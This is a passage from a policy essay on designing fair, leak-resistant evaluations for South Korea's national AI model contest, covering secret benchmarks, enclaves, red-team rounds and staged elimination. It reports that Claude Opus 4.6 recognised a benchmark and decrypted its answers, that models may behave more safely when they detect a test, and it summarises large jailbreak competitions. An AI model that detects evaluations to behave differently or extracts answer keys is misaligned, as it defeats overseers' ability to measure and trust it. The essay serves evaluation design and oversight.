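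A more secure method is to run the test inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's owner and an evaluator can use one without trusting each other. Both check a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software, then the owner sends in the model's weights and the evaluator the questions. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on.

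A pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute about harmful content in that country. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. Legal agreements and code review caused the main delays.

The pilot still required some trust in Google. The evaluators could not inspect all of the company's code for running the model, and Google's own services signed and checked the proof of what software was in the enclave. Many of the paper's authors also work for Google. The method would also have to work across many linked chips to handle the largest models.

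A ministry can require its own contestants to submit their weights and then run the models itself, so it doesn't need an enclave to test them. Running the models itself keeps the questions away from the teams and fixes which version of each model the ministry tests. Motif 3's 314 billion parameters take up about 628 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a single server with eight B200 chips. Enclaves would be more useful for comparing Korean models with foreign ones whose owners keep the weights secret.

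People can leak questions too. An organiser can limit that risk by letting few people see the whole test and barring question writers from working for contestants. Spare questions also help. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, never publishes the 500 questions that decide its leaderboard. It releases another 498 and holds 672 in reserve in case the hidden ones leak. For each of 13 models, scores on the hidden questions and the full benchmark were within 0.07 points of each other on the benchmark's own grading scale, so using only the hidden questions made little difference to the scores.

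A model that scores much higher on the released questions than on the hidden ones has probably trained on the released set, while an unusually high hidden score might point to a leak. But if a team had obtained both sets, the two scores would rise together, and comparing them would not reveal the leak.

### What South Korea and Japan keep secret

There is little public information about how secret the NIA benchmark is. The ministry and the NIA advertised for an agency to build the datasets, with applications due by 7 August 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Independent AI Models to Undergo Korean Evaluation*, so at least one outside organisation was meant to handle the questions. Kim described the August test as confidential, which could have meant that the ministry hid the questions or only that it had not yet released the results.

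The ministry has since published the subject areas and each team's score. It is unclear from press coverage whether the questions were new in August, whether the teams ever saw any, and whether the NIA ran the models on its own machines. If the NIA reused January's questions on models hosted by their developers, SK Telecom, Upstage and LG could have recorded the questions before August, but Motif could not. Nobody has reported that this happened. The ministry could rule it out by describing its procedure, without revealing any questions.

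Japan has said much more about its plans. Japan AISI's *JAI-Trust* (2026), a set of planning slides from the country's AI Safety Institute, describes a platform for testing the safety of generative AI, including models that only their owners can run. It aims to hide both the questions and the marking criteria from whoever runs the test, and to withhold the marks for individual answers. The planners compared four designs:

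| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the questions and the test software | Transparent | Can't prevent contamination |
| Users upload models to the institute's server | Easy comparison | Heavy load, and some models can't be uploaded |
| The server connects to a model the user hosts | The institute controls the process | More work for the user |
| The user's software connects to the server | Keeps the data secret and collects results | Hard to make transparent |

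They chose the last design. The user's software fetches a prompt from the server, runs it through the model and must return the answer before it can get the next prompt. Dummy prompts are mixed in so that the user can't tell which ones count, and the user receives only a final result. By May 2026 the team had a working prototype and had tried it on two models using an existing Japanese safety dataset.

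Dummy prompts hide the real test less well than they seem to. Every prompt still passes through the user's machine, so a developer could save them all and train on them. If half were dummies, the developer would waste half of that work but still cover the whole test. A dishonest user could also answer with a different, safer model. These weaknesses matter more in a contest with valuable prizes than when a company checks its own product.

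Japan AISI doesn't plan to give models an overall score and is considering hiding their names in comparisons. In the May slides, whether to keep the benchmark data secret at all was still an open question, because secrecy protects fairness but reduces transparency.

### Training for a test without seeing it

Volkswagen showed how a company can cheat on a test when it knows the test's form. European and American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and that ran the full emission controls only during the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that on the road these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

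Other diesels also did much worse on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014) that a sample of new diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit. A car maker could produce such a gap without Volkswagen's software by designing the engine around the conditions of the test.

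From September 2017 the European Union also required new models to pass a test on public roads, with measuring equipment attached to the car:

| Nitrogen oxides from diesel cars | Milligrams per km |
|---|---|
| Laboratory limit | 80 |
| Average measured on the road, 2014 study | about 560 |
| Most allowed on the road, new models from September 2017 | 168 |
| Most allowed on the road, new models from January 2020 | 114 |

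The last two figures are legal limits, not measurements, but later road tests have also generally found much lower emissions from the newer cars. Europe achieved this with a road test whose rules are public, including the permitted temperatures, altitudes and types of road. Trips vary so much within those rules that the easiest way to pass is to build a car that is clean in ordinary driving.

A hidden test in a familiar format is closer to the old laboratory test. If a ministry's secret mathematics questions look like public ones, a team can practise on those. Models can also detect tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it identified a benchmark and decrypted the answers. A safety test should therefore look like ordinary use, or it may measure only how a model behaves when it is being tested.

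*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) provides some evidence on held-out tests from a simulation of developers competing on 13 benchmarks. Making all the tests private, with a somewhat different mix of skills from the public versions, reduced gaming on some benchmarks but increased it on three. When the private tests had exactly the same mix as the public ones, gaming did not consistently rise or fall on any benchmark. In this simulation, at least, hiding the scores and questions had little effect unless the mix of skills also changed.

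*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam that hides the types of task as well as the questions. Teams would submit finished models before anyone outside a small committee knows whether the tasks involve, say, reasoning or extracting facts. The organisers would announce the input format, time limits and scoring method in advance.

South Korea's ministry consults the teams on its criteria, but some experts want even more notice. Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, said that if usability is to matter in the third round, the ministry should set specific targets and milestones so that companies can prepare and accept the result. A ministry could meet most of that request by announcing the task, such as answering tax enquiries, but not the form of the questions.

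Using surprise tasks makes the scores less accurate. Suppose a model's score typically varies by 10 points from one type of task to another, and the exam has ten types. The error in its average is then about 3 points (10/√10), even if each type has thousands of questions. A team could lose because the committee happened to pick tasks that suited its rivals. Adding more types of task would reduce the role of luck, but each type needs its own questions and marking scheme.

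Another approach is to publish the method for making questions but not the questions. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test for AI agents in electrical engineering, produces hidden cases by changing values in public ones, such as the demand for power or the location of a fault. Anyone can read the program that does this, but only the organiser knows the random seed, the starting number that determines which cases come out. A team can therefore generate as many practice cases as it likes. As with the desert race, practising this way is fine if the cases cover the job the organiser wants done, but it becomes a problem if the organiser treats the score as evidence of general ability.

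### Secrecy and the right to appeal

A team that loses on a hidden test can't check the questions or the answer key for mistakes, and neither can outsiders. After the January round, the ministry gave the two eliminated teams 10 days to appeal, according to The Korea Times, but that is little use to a team that can't see the test. M-GATE acknowledges that independent researchers can't reproduce its scores.

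Mistakes in a test can change its results substantially. OpenAI found its faulty SWE-bench Verified tasks by auditing them. Joshua Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected the mistakes in GSM8K, which was possible because its questions are public. Cruz and Aji recount that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. If GSM8K had been secret, people might still think the two models were equally good at it.

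Bad questions matter more in a contest when the margin is small. On a 500-item test worth 15 points, each question is worth 0.03 points. Upstage led LG by 0.9 points, equivalent to 30 questions, so a moderately flawed test could have reversed their order.

Most of this conflict disappears if secrecy is temporary. Cruz and Aji propose that the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted test before the exam. The hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, would let teams confirm later that nobody had swapped the questions. After scoring, the organisers would release the questions, the marking code and the test software. If someone found a mistake in the scoring during the exam, the organisers would disclose it, correct it and rerun every model.

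The proposal is untested, and the paper describing it acknowledges that it needs trustworthy organisers and people willing to write good questions. A ministry that publishes its questions has to replace them every round. One data seller reportedly charged 300,000 won for a difficult mathematics problem. At that price, 4,000 new questions would cost 1.2 billion won, about 3% of what one surviving team's chips cost for half a year. Exclusive, carefully checked questions would probably cost several times more, but the ministry could still afford them.

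New questions also make scores harder to compare between rounds, because one set may be easier than the next. The ministry could carry over a few secret questions to measure the difference in difficulty. That difference matters for tracking progress towards the 95% target but not for choosing between teams in the same round, because their models all answer the same questions.

Outside auditors could check the questions while they are still secret. The ministry might ask two or three specialists with no ties to the contestants to answer a random sample of questions and compare their answers with the key. If 5% of the questions were faulty, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one, though the specialists would still have to recognise it. The specialists could also hear appeals during the round. But contestants would have to trust people they hadn't chosen,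 and South Korea's organisers already complain of a shortage of suitable judges. Auditors therefore work better as a check before the test than as a substitute for publishing it afterwards.

Safety questions are the hardest to publish, because a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of one model may work on others already in use. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of such material or removing the harmful details. The ministry could give each team the prompts its own model failed on, allow time for repairs, and publish the rest of the safety test immediately. A team that failed would then have the evidence it needed to appeal, but it could also train its next model to refuse those exact prompts, so the ministry would need different ones for the next round.

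## Whether red-team rounds can reward safety

Even a hidden safety test uses a fixed list of questions. In a red-team round, people or programs try to make each model fail or cause harm, and they can change their approach after every answer. Such a round costs more than a fixed list and is harder to score fairly, so the case for it depends on how poorly a fixed list measures safety.

### What fixed safety questions reward

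A safety benchmark can reward general capability rather than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the capability of 26 chat models using twelve ordinary benchmarks, then compared the models' order by that score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

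| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capability. A ministry that gave safety points for TruthfulQA would mostly be rewarding the same abilities that its knowledge tests already reward.

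Those models are old now, and results from newer tests are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). In a larger group of 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. A ministry therefore can't assume that the most capable entrant is either the safest or the most dangerous.

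Safety benchmarks also differ in how they rank models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label did not. The paper sensibly doesn't call the safety benchmarks badly made, because safety may have many separate parts. But a ministry that picks one of them partly decides which model wins.

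Some of the scores are also easy to raise without making a model safer. One benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined asks a model to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every one and is right 52.7% of the time, so it scores

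2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models tested. Another benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which can reward incompetence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on that benchmark but last at recognising harmless records as harmless.

### A benchmark built by a contestant

LG AI Research, one of South Korea's contestants, has written its own safety benchmark, KGC-Safety, which it introduces in its *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026). The benchmark has 2,260 test cases, ten for each of 226 risks, including Korean ones such as prejudice against North Korean defectors and distortions of history. Each risk has five criteria. An OpenAI model marks the answers, and an answer that breaks any of the criteria counts as unsafe.

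The report also gives results for WildJailbreak, a benchmark that LG did not write. Both columns show the percentage of answers judged safe:

| Model | KGC-Safety | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 66.2 | 85.5 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG's earlier model) | 58.0 | 62.8 |

K-EXAONE beats its predecessor by 38 points on LG's test and by 27 on the other, which is fairly good evidence that LG made its model safer. The figures are poor evidence that it is safer than OpenAI's model, which it beats by 3.6 points on LG's test but trails by 8.3 on the other. LG chose the risks, wrote the criteria and trained the model, so it knew better than any rival could which answers would score well, even if it never trained on a test case.

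The benchmark covers Korean sensitivities, which foreign tests may miss. OpenAI's model gave safe answers to 94.6% of the cases about universal human values but only 86.3% of those about Korean sensitivities. A ministry could borrow LG's list of risks and have someone else write new cases.

To reward safety, a red-team round would also have to include harmless requests. Researchers usually measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), though newer work also considers helpfulness. KGC-Safety reports only the share of safe answers, so a model that refused everything would probably score close to 100%.

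The January expert committee read the teams' technical reports, so a score like 96.1 could sway judges even if it carried no points. Digital Today reported K-EXAONE's score as 97.83 instead, although the scores it gave for the OpenAI and Alibaba models match LG's.

### How a scored round could work

For a round that affects who stays in the contest, a ministry could proceed like this:

1. It publishes the kinds of harm that count, such as leaking personal data or making unauthorised payments, and a severity grade for each.
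2. It recruits attackers who have no ties to the teams and hides the models' names from them.
3. Every attacker spends the same time on every model, in an order that varies from one attacker to the next.
4. Judges who don't know which model they are looking at decide whether each attack succeeded.
5. The organisers also send each model harmless requests and deduct points for refusals.
6. Each team receives its own model's failures and has a few weeks to make repairs, then the attackers try again.

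Equal effort matters because almost any model fails eventually. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt in a hundred succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a model fails on 1% of attack attempts, attackers who try 300 times have a 95% chance of breaking it at least once. A second model that fails on 2% of attempts is half as safe, but if attackers try only 100 times, their chance of breaking it is 87%. The safer model is therefore more likely to end up with a failure on its record.

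Equal numbers of attempts don't help if the organisers record only whether any attempt succeeded. A model that fails on 1% of attempts and one that fails on 2% would both almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. The share of attempts that succeed is more informative, though the gap between these two models would be twice the typical error only after about 1,200 attempts on each. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it again. The organisers should therefore fix the attackers' working time as well as the number of attempts, and give little or no credit for repeating a trick.

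### What large public exercises found

The attackers in the biggest red-teaming exercises so far broke every model they were given. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes another. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describes a third, which the agency held in January 2026.

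| | Gray Swan, 2025 | Competition described by CAISI | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Almost 2,000 | Over 400 | Over 80, from 14 countries |
| Targets | 22 models in 44 scenarios | 13 models | Seven simulated apps, in English and regional languages |
| Scale | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 250,000 attempts | Three hours per attacker |
| Result | Over 62,000 successes, against every model | At least one success against every model | Every attacker solved at least one task in each language |

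In the 2025 competition, about one attempt in 29 succeeded. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single try made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, so a standard of "no successful attacks" would have eliminated every model. With ten tries, most models failed in nearly all the scenarios.

According to CAISI, the 13 models still "differed sharply" in how many attacks succeeded against them, and their ranking did not consistently follow capability. In the 2025 competition, capability and resistance to attack were also only weakly linked. A red-team round therefore seems to measure something that a ministry's other tests do not.

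However, none of the three was designed to choose a winner among the models. Gray Swan's $171,800 in prizes went to attackers, partly for their total number of successes, so they had good reason to spend their time where success came easily. OpenAI's o3 entered after attackers had already had weeks of practice, which may have made it look weaker than it was. In Singapore, the organisers gave each country one of two underlying models for the regional-language half, so differences between the models are mixed up with differences between languages and attackers.

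In Singapore's results, the simple average of success rates across IMDA's four broad kinds of attack was 38% in English and 46% in the regional languages, though one kind worked less often in the regional languages. South Korea's round should therefore include attacks in Korean. The same request also leaked data on some tries but not others, so the organisers would have to repeat each successful attack several times before relying on it.

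The ministry could build on work by South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which has already tested agents with its Singaporean counterpart on 12 realistic tasks, according to the web page for Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). The agents sometimes finished a task correctly but mishandled data, a failure that a score for completed tasks would miss. The Korean attackers in Singapore's own red-teaming challenge came through Naver's AI lab. Recruiting attackers through that lab would be awkward for the ministry, which disqualified Naver Cloud in January.

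### When the choice of attackers decides the winner

Amazon ran a contest in 2025 that ranked models by safety. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how five university teams built safe coding assistants from the same base model and five others built programs to attack them. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. Software checked for the flaws, and three security experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with a cyberattack.

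The attackers were far from equally good. These are their success rates in the third tournament against the two best defenders:

| Attacker's rank | Against the first-placed defender | Against the second-placed defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **14.6%** | **17.1%** |

The first-placed defender won because it held up better against the two strongest attackers. Without the strongest, attackers would have succeeded in 7.1% of their conversations with the first-placed defender and 5.0% of those with the runner-up, reversing the order. The gap between the two defenders varied so much from one attacker to another that its typical error is about 5 points, roughly twice the gap itself. The error would be 1.6 points if the 1,000 conversations each defender faced were independent.

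Recruiting more attackers would help more than having each of them try more often. With 30 attackers who varied as much as Amazon's did, the error would fall to about 2 points, and a ministry could then take a gap of 4 points or more fairly seriously. The error figure is a rough estimate from five programs, and human attackers may vary more or less than those programs did. Three teams can appear in six orders, so five of the 30 attackers could take each order.

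The contest identified the worst defender much more clearly. Every attacker's success rate was at least 28 points higher against the fifth-placed defender than against the first.

Weighting unsafe conversations by severity could also have changed the ranking. The challenge treated flawed code and help with a cyberattack as equally bad. The winner wrote flawed code in 143 conversations and helped with an attack in 3, while the third-placed defender's counts were 99 and 32. The third-placed team had fewer unsafe conversations in total, but it ranked lower partly because another 119 conversations, recorded as "failures" and probably technical ones, counted against it. If the organisers had ignored those failures and given help with an attack at least 1.6 times the weight of flawed code, the winner would still have finished ahead of it. Both choices are defensible, but a ministry has to make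 them before it knows which team will benefit.

### Blanket refusals and patched attacks

A model that refuses everything can't say anything dangerous, so Amazon's challenge made refusals expensive. Sahai and colleagues compared each assistant's usefulness on harmless tasks with that of the base model, then calculated

final score = share of conversations defended × (usefulness / 100)⁴

An assistant that kept 95% of the base model's usefulness lost about 19% of its score. In the first tournament, one team defended 87.1% of its conversations but kept only 74.7% of the usefulness. Its final score was 27.1, and it finished behind a team that defended 50.3% and lost no usefulness.

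The fourth power was a choice, and without it the cautious team would have scored 65.0 and finished third instead of fourth. By the third tournament, every team had kept at least 95% of the usefulness, so the penalty seems to have worked.

South Korea's teams don't share a base model, so the ministry would need another way to judge usefulness. It could require every model to answer, say, 95% of a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, such as questions from nurses about overdoses. These requests have to resemble the attacks. Amazon's organisers started disguising harmless tasks as attacks after the second tournament, because an assistant that could easily tell the two apart would appear more useful than it was. They later found it hard to keep up with the attackers' new ideas, and suggested requiring the attackers to help write the harmless tasks.

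Teams can also fix the weaknesses exposed by attacks they have seen without making their models much safer against other attacks. In Amazon's contest, defenders trained on data from earlier tournaments and became steadily harder to attack in similar ways. The rankings swung widely because defenders that had done badly had more examples to learn from, and the most successful attackers had shown everyone what to defend against. Sahai and colleagues recognised that this could tempt teams to save their best techniques for a later round.

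A ministry can measure patching if the attackers bring new attacks after the repair period as well as the old ones. Suppose 10% of attacks on each of two models succeed before repairs:

| | Old attacks after repair | New attacks after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1% | 9% |
| Team B | 3% | 4% |

Team A looks better if the ministry repeats only the old attacks, but its model has mostly learned to recognise them. Team B has made its model safer against attacks it had not seen. Only the new attacks should count towards the final score, and the ministry should pay attackers per round so that they gain nothing by saving their best ideas. It would also need some new attackers each round. Gray Swan held its competition on hidden malicious instructions at least six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the ministry should be able to find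 people with recent experience.

The organisers could also try every successful attack on all the other models, much as DARPA's cyber contest tested repairs against inputs that any team had found. CAISI found that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was less likely. But an attack is most likely to work on the model it was designed for, so the organisers should exclude that model when they compare how models did against the attack.

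Even in realistic scenarios, a model may recognise the test and behave more safely than it would in ordinary use, so a well-run round can still overstate the model's safety.

### A gate or a ranking?

The evidence supports using a red-team round mainly to screen out unsafe models rather than to rank the rest. Amazon's results were enough to identify a clearly weak defender, but not to rank the top two reliably.

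The difficulty is where to set the standard. Zero successes is too strict for minor failures, since every model in the large exercises had some. For the gravest harms a ministry might insist on zero, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a model fails once in every 100 attempts, it still has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 attempts without a failure:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The attackers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers with the same skill and time. Testing safes has the same problem, and independent laboratories rate many safes by how many minutes of attack they withstand.

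A fixed pass mark would also be easier or harder to meet depending on which attackers the ministry recruited. One remedy is to have them attack a well-known open model as a reference alongside the contestants' models, without knowing which is which. A team would fail if its model's rate of serious failures were clearly higher than the reference model's. Better attackers would raise both rates, so the standard would change much less from round to round. However, if the reference model were unsafe, equally unsafe models would pass, so the ministry would still need an absolute limit for the worst harms.

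Red-team results could count toward the ranking when the gaps between models are wide. CAISI's 13 models differed sharply enough that a buyer would want to know their order. With 30 attackers and a typical error of 2 points, the ministry could reward a team for beating a rival by more than 4 points and treat smaller gaps as ties. If it divided 15 points in exact proportion to the success rates, chance differences in which attackers were recruited would affect the ranking.

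The ministry would also have to decide in advance what to do if every team failed. DARPA could keep its prize money in 2004 when no vehicle finished, but South Korea's teams need their chips to keep training. A workable rule might let them continue but withhold a model's public release, and any government contract for it, until it passes.

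## Whether staged elimination finds the better model

Staged selection removes contestants in rounds, so an organiser can spend more on testing each model as the field shrinks. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attack attempts per model, so red-teaming five models this thoroughly takes 15,000 attempts, while two models need only 6,000. A ministry could use inexpensive benchmarks to drop the weakest entrants, then red-team only the finalists.

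That order is risky for safety, because the team with the safest model may be eliminated before anyone tests that model against attacks. Giving safety substantial weight in the early cuts would reduce the risk, but the ministry would then rely on its cheapest safety tests.

### Why organisers limit the field

Staged elimination also lets a government give more resources to the teams that advance. South Korea offered each team 512 B200 chips at the start and about 1,000 in the third round, when fewer teams remained.

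Economists have another argument for small fields. In *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995), Curtis Taylor modelled a research tournament in which firms pay for random draws, each of which may produce a better invention. The best invention at the deadline wins the prize. In a crowded field each firm is less likely to win, so it stops drawing sooner. Taylor concluded that the organiser should restrict entry.

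Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee went further in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999), where they found that the best number of contestants is two for a large class of contests. The Tullock formula gives a simplified version of the argument. With n equal teams competing for a prize worth V, total effort is V(n − 1)/n and each team expects a profit of V/n². An organiser that charges every team its expected profit as an entry fee collects V/n, so the contest costs it

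V − V/n = V(n − 1)/n

The organizer pays an amount equal to the effort it gets, so each unit of effort costs the same however many teams compete. But each team also has fixed costs, which are lowest in total with two teams, the fewest a contest can have. In South Korea, the ministry pays much of the fixed cost by supplying the chips.

The organiser still has to choose the right two firms. Fullerton and McAfee showed that ordinary auctions for places can pick the wrong ones, and proposed an auction in which every bidder pays whether or not it wins a place. Such an auction favours firms that can do the research cheaply, but a ministry would not learn from it which firms build safe models.

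*Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (Sherwin Rosen, 1986) analyses how effort changes from round to round. In a three-round knockout among eight equal teams, where each match is a simple Tullock contest, a team spends a quarter of the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing, and expects to keep another quarter as profit. If only the champion gets a prize, worth 64, each finalist spends 16 and expects a profit of 16. Reaching the final is therefore worth 16, so each semifinalist spends 4 and expects a profit of 4, and each team in the first round spends only 1. The organiser therefore makes four of its seven eliminations in the round where teams make the least effort.

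To get an effort of 16 in every round, it has to pay the teams that lose later too:

| Result | Prize when only the champion is paid | Prizes that keep effort equal |
|---|---|---|
| Out in round 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Out in round 2 | 0 | 48 |
| Loses the final | 0 | 96 |
| Wins the final | 64 | 160 |
| **Effort per team in each round** | **1, 4, 16** | **16, 16, 16** |

The last step is the largest (64 instead of 48) because a finalist has no later round to reach. South Korea gives every surviving team chips for the next round, which should keep teams working hard from the start, but they will still work on whatever earns points.

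### What repeated cuts cost

Each cut can remove the best team by mistake. If the best team faces a 10% risk at each of three cuts, the chance that it goes out at one of them is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

In practice the risk probably rises as teams are eliminated, because finishing last of five takes worse luck than finishing last of three. Suppose one team is truly 1 point better than four equal rivals, and each round's scores have new random errors, typically of 1 point. The best team then has a 5% chance of finishing last of five, 7% of finishing last of four, 11% of finishing last of three and 24% of losing a final between two.

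South Korea plans to stop at two teams, and in this example the best team would be one of them 79% of the time. An organiser that wants a single winner after four rounds could choose in several ways. The costs below use the ministry's figure of about 40 billion won per team per round:

| Method | Best team wins | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the top scorer after round 1 and support it alone | 49% | 320 billion won |
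| Cut the lowest scorer each round, on that round's scores | 60% | 560 billion won |
| Keep all five and average four rounds of scores | 79% | 800 billion won |

Staged elimination is better than a quick decision, but it discards information from earlier rounds. An organiser could improve on the 60% without running more tests by basing each cut on the average score from all rounds so far. This works less well in South Korea, where both the models and the tests change between rounds, so an old score is less informative about the current model.

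A wrong cut also makes little difference when the teams are close, which is when wrong cuts are most likely. Safety is an exception, since two models with nearly equal total scores can differ greatly in how often they do harm.

The organiser seldom finds out that it eliminated the wrong team. A team that loses its chips usually falls behind, while the survivors improve with the chips they receive, so the decision can look right a year later.

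### How NIST chose its ciphers

The strongest precedent for staged public testing comes from cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run three long contests for methods that protect data. The first produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher now used almost everywhere. The second produced SHA-3, a hash function, which makes short fingerprints of files. In the third, NIST sought encryption and digital signature methods that would withstand a quantum computer.

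| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for entries | 1997 | 2007 | 2016 |
| First round | 15 | 51 | 69 |
| Second round | 5 | 14 | 26 |
| Third round | None | 5 | 7 finalists, 8 alternates |
| Chosen | 1 in 2000 | 1 in 2012 | 4 in 2022, 1 more in 2025 |

NIST published the designs and invited everyone to attack them. It offered no prize money, but cryptographers gain a reputation by breaking well-known designs. Entrants could also improve their own chances by breaking a rival's design. At the first AES conference, in 1998, cryptographers found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, soon after hearing its designers present it.

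This arrangement makes gaming difficult because designers can prepare for known attacks, which is worth doing anyway, but can't know what rivals will try next year. A wrong cut also does less harm, since anyone can keep using a design that NIST has dropped. BLAKE lost the SHA-3 final, but many programmers use its faster successor, BLAKE2.

### Two late breaks

In the post-quantum contest, two entries failed after years of review. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was one of the seven finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, an encryption scheme, was an alternate that NIST advanced to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

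Rainbow and SIKE had both been in NIST's contest since late 2017. With rounds as frequent as South Korea's, Rainbow would have survived eight before anyone broke it, and SIKE would have survived nine. If NIST had made its final choice in 2020, when it named the finalists, it could easily have chosen Rainbow.

Still, the process worked, because neither scheme became a standard. NIST had taken its time and kept a reserve of entries based on different mathematics. Two of the five methods it eventually chose, SPHINCS+ and HQC, had been alternates in the third round. If NIST had kept only the top seven entries, it would have lost both.

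### How a language model differs from a cipher

This success depended partly on the subject, because anyone can check a claimed break of a cipher by running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key. Every language model in the large red-team exercises failed some of the time, so attackers can only estimate how often a model fails and argue about how much each failure matters.

A cipher also has one job and stays the same for decades. AES has been a standard since 2001, so its three years of review were short compared with the time it has been in use. South Korea's contestants replace their models every six months, so a year of attacks on one model would be partly out of date for the next. Some weaknesses carry over, so the old attacks are worth keeping and rerunning.

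Open designs also help less with language models than with ciphers. A cryptographer can read a cipher's full description and reason about why it should be secure, but outsiders have no comparable way to reason about the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a language model's weights. Publishing the weights does let many more people attack the model, but it also gives criminals a copy that nobody can recall.

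A ministry could copy NIST's incentives more easily than its timetable. It could give each team access to its rivals' models and award points for every serious failure that independent judges confirm. With only three teams left, two might agree to attack each other less or concentrate on the third, so the ministry would also need outside attackers. Even then, a few weeks of attacks couldn't show that a language model has no serious flaws, since the world's cryptographers took more than four years to find a fatal flaw in a published scheme.

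### A field that grew back

South Korea's contest stopped following its original plan at the first cut. The ministry removed two teams in January instead of one and let any company apply for the empty place, including the two it had just eliminated, according to DigitalToday. Companies that had failed to get into the contest in 2025, including Motif, could also apply again.

Motif narrowly beat a startup called Trillion Labs for the place in February. The ministry gave it 768 B200 chips, 1.75 billion won for preparing its own data and 10 billion won for shared data, DigitalToday reported. Motif had from February to July to build its model, while the other three had from January to June, and the ministry judged all four together in August.

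Motif, which the ministry had turned down in 2025, had the highest AAII score of the four a year later. Practice may have inflated the score, and the ministry still eliminated Motif in August, but the result suggests that the first selection, based on documents and presentations, was far from precise. The replacement round partly corrected that. A standing rule that lets one outsider challenge for a place each round would partly correct later mistakes too, though the ministry would have to pay for another team's chips.

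### Rules written with the contestants

The ministry has also reopened the criteria before each round. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung says the ministry described the project from the beginning as a game with a moving target. The third round began in September 2026, and in early October officials were still discussing with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage how to judge it. According to ZDNet Korea, Ryu said the ministry will ask each company to confirm in writing that it understands the criteria once they are final. That should prevent another dispute like Motif's.

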